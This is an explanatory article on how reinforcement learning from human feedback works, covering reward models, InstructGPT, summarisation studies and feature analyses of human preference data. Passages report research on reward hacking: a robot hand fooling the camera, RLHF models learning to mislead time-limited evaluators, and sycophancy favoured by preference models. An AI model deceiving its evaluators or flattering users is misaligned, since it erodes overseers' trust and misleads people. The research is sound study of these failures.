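# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback works: human preferences as a training target, and whether the training teaches or elicits

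## How RLHF works, and two explanations of its success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People mark the better of two outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to get high scores from that network. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models, the networks behind chatbots, in 2019. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as its training method.

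RLHF takes little compute compared with the training that comes before it, yet it helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Researchers disagree about why it has such a large effect. Some attribute it to the human judgements, and others to abilities the model had before RLHF.

### The base model and the three steps

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This first stage is called pretraining, and everything after it is post-training. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued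 with George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and drifted into notes on internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, also gave the correct name, added the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

The method that became standard for getting from one behaviour to the other has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

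RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers to a range of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but only the tokens of the answer count towards the error. After this the model replies in the form of an answer. But it has only practised reproducing particular texts, and the procedure doesn't identify which of the model's own answers are bad.

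The second step supplies that signal. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt and a person says which is better, which makes a preference comparison. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, not necessarily correct, and that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. A reward model then trains on these comparisons. It is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer.

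To get from choices to scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, and the correction is stronger in the second case.

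The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some random error. This is a large simplification, because the single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen layout, as Lambert points out in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. He also notes that the classical theorem behind a single utility number requires consistent preferences, while real ones shift with context and can be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

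Reinforcement learning is the third step. The model in training is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. People take no part in this loop. Their judgements enter only through the reward model, which can score as many new answers as the computing budget allows. The policy trains to maximise

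E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the one from the first step. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 points from that answer's score, and the shift is worthwhile only if the score is high enough to make up for it. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model, even when moving further away would raise its score.

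The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Without it, a policy can find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as overoptimisation. The penalty also gives the objective an exact solution, in which the answers the starting model could give all remain possible but become more or less likely according to their scores.

Not every early system followed all three steps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a parallel effort at Anthropic that left out supervised fine-tuning on written examples. The team started with a model trained to behave as though a fixed introductory prompt were always present, a method they liken to simple prompting. Crowdworkers talked with the models and picked the better of two replies at each turn, mostly by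 their own idea of "helpful". In the team's view, the only essential steps are collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and doing reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n sampling and verifiable rewards

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model's parameters don't change, so any improvement comes from choosing among answers it could already write. Researchers therefore often use best-of-n as a baseline for measuring what training adds.

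Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop of the third step but generally drops the reward model. Instead, a program checks each answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, the model must answer 77 when asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and code it writes must pass a set of tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training shifts it towards whatever led to correct answers. Lambert and his collaborators coined the term in 2024 in their work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Much of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities comes from RLVR, because ability is easy to measure when answers can be checked. This evidence does not automatically apply to RLHF, because the two methods reward different things.

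In 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training sequence. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. The preference stage can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. DeepSeek put a large RLVR run near the start and finished with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference. Some newer recipes use heavy reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then train a single model to match all of them. RLHF remains the tool for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tone. Rubric rewards, in which a language model grades an answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, are now also used for these qualities.

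### InstructGPT, the result to be explained

InstructGPT was the main early evidence for RLHF as a general method for language models. Ouyang and colleagues started from three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings. They used about 13,000 prompts with written answers for supervised fine-tuning, and about 31,000 further prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

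The comparisons came from 33,207 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the whole set holds between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs are far from independent, since all those for a prompt come from a single ranking. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The data therefore combine many people's judgements across prompts, but rarely average several people's views of the same answer.

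Training contractors picked the same answer as each other 72.6% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. In a separate group, whose judgements never entered the training data, the figure was 77.3%. The researchers behind an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the contractors were not unusually careless, and reasonable people often differ on which of two answers is better.

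Even so, the effect on the finished models was large. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had probably not just learned the quirks of its trainers.

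The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and people had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and got similar results. A more important limit is that the comparison measures only which answer a contractor liked better, and contractors can prefer a small model's answers even when it knows far less than a large one. On several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF lowered scores. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss, and the versions known as InstructGPT were trained with that mixture.

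Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at a million billion operations per second.

### Two explanations

One explanation for RLHF's success is that a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons is a better training target than any hand-written measure, because the comparisons reflect fine distinctions between better and worse answers that no such measure captures. A hand-written measure is a score whose formula or criteria people specify in advance, such as the number of words an answer shares with a reference text.

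The other explanation is that the base model could already produce good answers within a practical number of attempts, and RLHF trains it to produce them reliably. This is elicitation. Teaching would give the model an ability it could not previously show within that number of attempts.

The idea about the target was present from the start. Bai and colleagues chose human feedback partly because they expected, but had not yet shown, that it would have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. InstructGPT offers some indirect support. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The team attributed this to the collections favouring tasks that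 are easy to score automatically, like classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the academic collections also had less varied prompts, as the team acknowledges, so the experiment cannot isolate the value of human comparisons.

OpenAI interpreted its own result as elicitation. Its post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. The post argues that the procedure had little capacity to teach because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. But the small amount of training does not show that the model learned nothing new.

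The paper's experiments give more direct evidence. Two of its authors each spent an hour looking for text to add before GPT-3's prompts that would make it follow instructions. Adding the better text, without any further training, cut the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT could also often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data were about 96% English and contained very little code. On one code question, GPT-3 without this fine-tuning gave an answer in about half of its attempts. In that case, the training seems to have made the model do regularly what the base model did intermittently, though this is a single hand-picked example and InstructGPT's own answer was not quite right.

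Lambert has argued for the elicitation theory of post-training, but he now thinks it probably holds only for lighter post-training recipes, because the use of reinforcement learning has grown, chiefly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek used about 5% as much computation on reinforcement learning for R1 as on pretraining, and the share at leading companies has been rising since.

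The two explanations concern different parts of the process, which are easy to tell apart in best-of-n sampling. The starting model writes the candidate answers, and the reward model chooses among them. Even an excellent reward model cannot help if every candidate is bad, and one that only counts words may pass over a good candidate. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because each update changes what the policy writes next. Over many rounds, the policy could in principle reach answers that the starting model would almost never have given. If that happens on a large scale in RLHF, elicitation fails as an explanation, but the claim about human comparisons could still hold. If a short list of criteria guided the training as well as people's comparisons do, the claim about human comparisons would fail, and elicitation would be unaffected.

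## Why human comparisons can beat a hand-written measure

The case for human comparisons as a training target has four premises:

1. People recognise good answers that they could neither define nor write themselves.
2. Comparisons between answers record that recognition.
3. A network can recover it from the records and extend it to answers nobody has compared.
4. Optimising what the network recovers gives better behaviour than optimising a hand-written measure.

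*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) stated the core of this argument as two assumptions: that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. The paper defended both mainly by intuition. The argument needs all four premises, so it fails on any task where one of them is false.

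### A backflip, and games with a known score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Both the reward model and the policy were trained at the same time, while people kept comparing new clips. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

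The team also tried to write the reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, gives the formula, which took two hours to write. In words, it is:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

This formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, and rewards it more when it is high up. It has no term for a clean landing or smooth movement. The robot trained on the formula did flip, but the team found the result "a lot less elegant". This experiment is only an illustration. The researchers tried only one formula, and they supplied the comparisons and judged the outcome themselves. A few more hours of tuning might have narrowed the gap.

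For a stricter test, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the learner. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, results were mixed. Training on the true reward did better on Breakout, Space Invaders and Q\*bert. With human feedback, the Q\*bert player never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method "failed to work at all" on Q\*bert and Breakout.

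Human feedback worked better than the game's score on Enduro, a racing game in which a beginner moving at random rarely overtakes anyone. The score therefore gives little guidance early on, while people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. On a walking task called Ant, human comparisons also beat artificial ones computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Someone had already put that criterion into words, so the Ant result is weak evidence about qualities that nobody can define.

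The losses are consistent with the argument, because in Breakout the score is the goal and a reward model can at best approximate it. Comparisons should help where nobody can write the goal down, or where the written score gives too little guidance along the way.

The same experiments showed two weaknesses. People can judge only what they see, and one robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The reward model also predicted people's judgements poorly once the policy's behaviour moved away from what they had judged. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

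### Summaries that readers prefer

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so summarisation tests the argument better than Atari does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate those summaries, then applied RLHF with 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries.

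In an earlier OpenAI project, contractors had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team put much of its effort into the contractors, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On a subset of the comparisons, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

People compared each model's summary with the poster's own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate. RLHF also made summaries longer, which accounts for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's lead over its imitation-trained counterpart. After a correction for length, the RLHF model's summaries still won against the posters' about 65% of the time.

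Readers thus recognised summaries better than the ones people had written. However, the writers were Reddit users quickly writing a line or two, and the contractors might have written better ones. Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to put the same labelling effort into new, high-quality example summaries, so their result doesn't show that a model learns more from an hour of comparing than from an hour of writing examples.

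Comparisons lose information because each one records which summary a person preferred but not why. In one of the hard cases, a woman whose mother had left her when she was a teenager was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four contractors chose the first and three chose the second. Both choices are reasonable, and the reward model has to learn how much weight to give coverage relative to accuracy from thousands of such choices.

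With longer answers, people may also record something other than quality. Lambert's early Interconnects essay *How RLHF actually works* describes annotators reading two coherent answers of several paragraphs each, choosing between them, normally on style, and checking facts for only part of the data, if any.

After training on these records, the reward model agreed with contractors almost as often as they agreed with each other. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, the rates were 69.7% and 70.8%. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with contractors 56.9% of the time, as did always picking the longer summary. On summaries of news articles, which the reward model had never trained on, it agreed with contractors 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% between contractors.

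The reward model made systematic errors, though. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58.4% of the time.

### Two summaries with equal word overlap

A made-up example shows what word overlap misses. Suppose a Reddit user's brother lent money to the user's roommate, who won't pay it back. The reference summary is "Roommate refuses to repay the money he got from my brother. Should I step in?" Two models offer these alternatives:

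- Summary A: "My brother lent my roommate money and never got it back."
- Summary B: "My roommate lent my brother money and never got it back."

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Adjacent word pairs shared | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Longest shared sequence, gaps allowed | 3 words | 3 words |
| Who owes the money | The roommate (true) | The brother (false) |

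The first three rows correspond to the usual variants of ROUGE, and all three are ties. But a reader who knows the post sees at once that summary B blames the wrong person.

Suppose the reward model also starts out giving both summaries the same score. When a reader picks A, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes A's score up relative to B's. The two summaries contain the same eleven words, so the reward model can learn only from the word order, which here determines who lent money to whom. A single pair would not teach it to track such relations in general, but the full set of comparisons seems to have been enough for a network already pretrained on a large amount of text. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in existing summaries, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When contractors made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model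 scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

Someone could write a rule to catch swapped roles, another to catch a dropped "not", and another to catch a passing detail presented as the main point. The argument for comparisons is that this list has no obvious end. However, ROUGE is a weak alternative to comparisons, and a language model that grades answers against written criteria is a much stronger one.

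### Optimising word overlap instead

A measure that predicts people's choices may not work well as a training target. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE and the reward model as targets using best-of-n sampling. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post with their 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, selected the one each measure scored highest, and had people judge the selections. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. This is the cleanest evidence in the study for the fourth premise, because the same model wrote all the candidates and the difference came entirely from the measure used to select them.

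ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with contractors about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF model. The reward model still agreed with contractors 62% of the time on the RLHF model's summaries.

The reference summaries, which Reddit users wrote, may have been part of the problem. Readers preferred the RLHF model's summaries to them, so a measure that rewards resemblance to the references had a mediocre target.

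Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that word overlap did far better with better references. They used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts matching sequences of one to four words and penalises answers that are too short. Strong language models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference answers. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references matched people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

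The team then ran reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.6, while training on a reward model raised it to 45.9. BLEU was somewhat further behind on a smaller Qwen model and slightly ahead on a Llama model. A language model graded these tests, but two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. They found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

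This is a serious objection to the claim that a simple formula makes a poor target, but the formula depends on the quality of the references. When a small, weak model wrote them, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, below that of the length rule. In the main training runs, people wrote a little under half of the pool's references, and the rest came from models like ChatGPT, which had itself been trained with RLHF. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different. The method needs a person or model that can already write a good answer to every training prompt. Comparisons don't need a reference answer, so their advantage should be greatest where no good answer exists yet.

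### What later practice kept

Comparisons remain the standard form of human preference data. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave them more consistently, and Lambert reports that training on rankings is still common practice. Annotators often use a five- or eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but the reward model usually trains only on which answer they preferred.

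Developers also still collect new comparisons as the model changes. They replaced the continuous loop of 2017 with large batches. Stiennon and colleagues alternated these batches with retraining, and Meta later went through 14 such stages for its Llama 2 models. Lambert considers data from the current family of models important, though he notes that the need for it is not well documented. The biggest change is that language models now supply part of the preference data. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public.

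### When judging is as hard as doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues assumed that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it, but they noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question takes as much work as answering it. They expected the assumption to hold again once the system had to explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a very similar case. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and gave an argument for its choice, which evaluators had three minutes to judge. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After RLHF with a reward model trained on judgements of this task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while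 the model's accuracy barely improved.

In a second experiment, programmers had ten minutes to judge code and could run it on their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after the model was trained. The model was rewarded when its code passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check programs, so this was not strictly RLHF.

The time limits matter a great deal. The correct answers about the passages came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Judging an answer may well be easier than producing one for someone with enough time and knowledge, but RLHF needs judging to be easy enough for the person hired to do it in the minutes available.

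Paid reviewers also miss flaws in ordinary code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to critique code, and these critics caught more bugs than contractors paid for code review. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer of these false reports, so help from a model can restore some of the judge's advantage.

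Long proofs are still harder to judge. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap, which was repaired a year later. Finding the gap was easier than fixing it, but finding it still took one of the field's best experts.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems, with two or three referees for each solution. Referees repeatedly complained that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little detail on the hardest ones, the kind of flaw a hurried reader would miss. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded the most error-prone of the four AI systems and still counted 24 distinct errors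 in 13 of the 16 remaining proofs. Grading even university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) took 48 evaluators with advanced training more than 1,000 hours. By contrast, contractors in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison.

Choosing between two failed proofs can be harder still. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues this for language models that grade proofs. Grading may be easier than solving when the verdict is only right or wrong, but a model that can't solve the problem may be unable to tell which failed attempt is closer to a solution. It may also mark down a promising idea because the idea exposes new obstacles. A person comparing two wrong proofs faces the same difficulty.

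In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid the problem by having a program check the answer, as in RLVR. A flaw can be just as hard to spot in a long policy analysis or legal advice, but no program can check these in the same way.

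## How much of human preference a short list of features can predict

Researchers can list qualities in plain words, such as polite, relevant or detailed, and have a language model score each answer on each quality. This is a stronger alternative to human comparisons than measuring word overlap. If a short list predicts people's choices as well as a reward model does, then someone could have written down most of the distinctions that the comparisons capture.

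Most tests of this idea use logistic regression. Each quality becomes a feature, a number f for how much more of the quality answer A has than answer B. The regression gives each feature a weight w and adds up the results:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that an answer's score has to be a weighted sum of the listed features. A reward model, by contrast, can compute the score in any way a large network allows. Someone chooses the features, then fits the weights to the comparisons.

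### Length alone

The shortest list has one feature, the length of the answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer of two answers was preferred, and trained a reward model on each dataset for comparison.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Reward model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | Annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% |
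| Stack, technical questions | Votes on StackExchange | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so length alone accounted for between 44% and 50% of the reward models' gain over chance. When the team balanced the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers didn't win more often, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, which means it had learned little besides length.

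Singhal and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the three datasets, language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. When the reward came from the learned reward models instead, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The simulated judges' preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time on the three datasets, even though on two of them these answers were longer than the ones from length training. The team suspects that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the model to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

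These were small, early reward models, and their weakness explains part of the result. On Stack, training the reward model on length-balanced pairs led to a policy whose answers beat the standard RLHF policy's 57% of the time and averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. The Stack comparisons contained information about preferences other than length, and the reward model learned more of it when length no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

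### Twenty-three named features

A longer list came much closer to matching a strong reward model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The team used a language model to generate possible features and merged those that meant the same thing. For each conversation, GPT-4 then labelled which of the two candidate answers was more truthful, concise, friendly, authoritative and so on, or whether they tied. Each of the 23 features therefore took the value +1, −1 or 0.

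On 1,000 comparisons held out from training, the regression picked the answer people had preferred 71.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. The difference is too small to show that either model is better, because the figures come from separate evaluations and a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of roughly three points either way.

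Each feature had only a small effect on its own. The strongest raised an answer's probability of winning from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The formula adds the weights together, so if five features of that strength all favour the same answer, its predicted chance of winning is 77%.

One of the strongest predictors was agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs, biases and preferences. It still ranked near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or removed other features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked first. People were also more likely to prefer a truthful answer, other things being equal.

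A separate experiment shows how these two can conflict. It used prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would be less convincing.

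A short list of features was enough to show that the comparisons favored responses that agree with the user, a preference few developers would put in a hand-written measure.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

The list in that study came from guesses about what people might care about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted the features from the data instead. Their method has three steps:

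1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content, and the team subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active parts, compresses the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model marks which answer fits the description better in 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature.
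3. Logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, with the difference in length held constant.

The team measured prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given a random pair where people chose answer A and another where they chose answer B, AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

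Across five datasets, the features averaged an AUC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, averaged 0.766.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes between chatbots) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (talks about values and disputed topics) | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (answers written to express diverse values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
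| Reddit (votes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, which matches the average of the five shares in the last column. Dividing the features' average gain (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives 65% instead, because this method gives more weight to datasets where the reward model's gain is larger.

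On HH-RLHF, Sharma's team nearly matched a large preference model with 23 features, while the automatic method recovered less than a third of the available gain. The studies used different subsets and different measures, but a likely reason for the gap is that Sharma's team had GPT-4 score the features after reading the whole conversation. The automatic method used an embedding model that processed each answer separately, without the prompt, so it could easily miss whether an answer addressed what the user had asked.

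The other results fit this explanation. A regression on all 1,536 numbers averaged only about 0.70, so roughly two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model existed before the autoencoder's compression. Raising the number of features from 32 to 128 didn't help either. The missing signal seems to be mostly information that the embeddings lacked, so these results are little evidence about whether people could put it into words.

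Two choices in the study limit how widely its result applies. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those comparisons and embeddings are unlikely to capture it, so the results concern matters of taste. The regression also used the features' numerical values rather than their descriptions, and the two correlated only loosely, at 0.33 on average. Still, the descriptions were not arbitrary. When Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

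### The same feature with opposite signs

Movva and colleagues also tested the same features across datasets, using a language model to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a feature. Several effects changed direction:

- A flippant joke in place of real advice raised an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena and lowered them in HH-RLHF.
- An informal, expressive tone helped strongly on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the features tested.
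- A critical stance that stresses harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

Preferences about safety split the same way. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the refused requests were often for toxic content. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points.

The same list of features could cover all these datasets, but the weights would have to vary. Someone writing a measure by hand might think of humour, tone and refusals, but without people's comparisons of responses, they would have to guess whether the people in a particular setting prefer more or less of each, and how strongly.

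### Turning comparisons into written criteria

A third approach has a language model write the criteria. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles, and derives the principles from judgements. A language model takes one comparison at a time and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how often applying each rule selects the preferred answer, and discards those that don't help. A language model then judges new pairs by the remaining rules.

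The team tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four human judgements each, using 65 pairs to write the rules and 65 others to test them. With the rules, GPT-4o's choices matched people's about as often as when it was simply told to pick the better answer, presumably because it could already predict fairly well what people like.

To test whether rules could carry information, Findeis and colleagues reversed every human label. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without rules and 66% with rules written from the reversed data. The rules clearly conveyed some information, but less than they might have, since reversing GPT-4o's original verdicts would have produced about 73% agreement. The team also acknowledges that a reward model trained on extensive data might do better than its rules.

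By 2025, written criteria could compete with such a reward model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model propose criteria for each comparison, check whether a judge using them would pick the preferred answer, and revise them if not. They then kept a small, varied set of these criteria. Using 70 comparisons, they produced a rubric with five headings and specific checks under each. With this rubric, Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A reward model built from the same model and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%.

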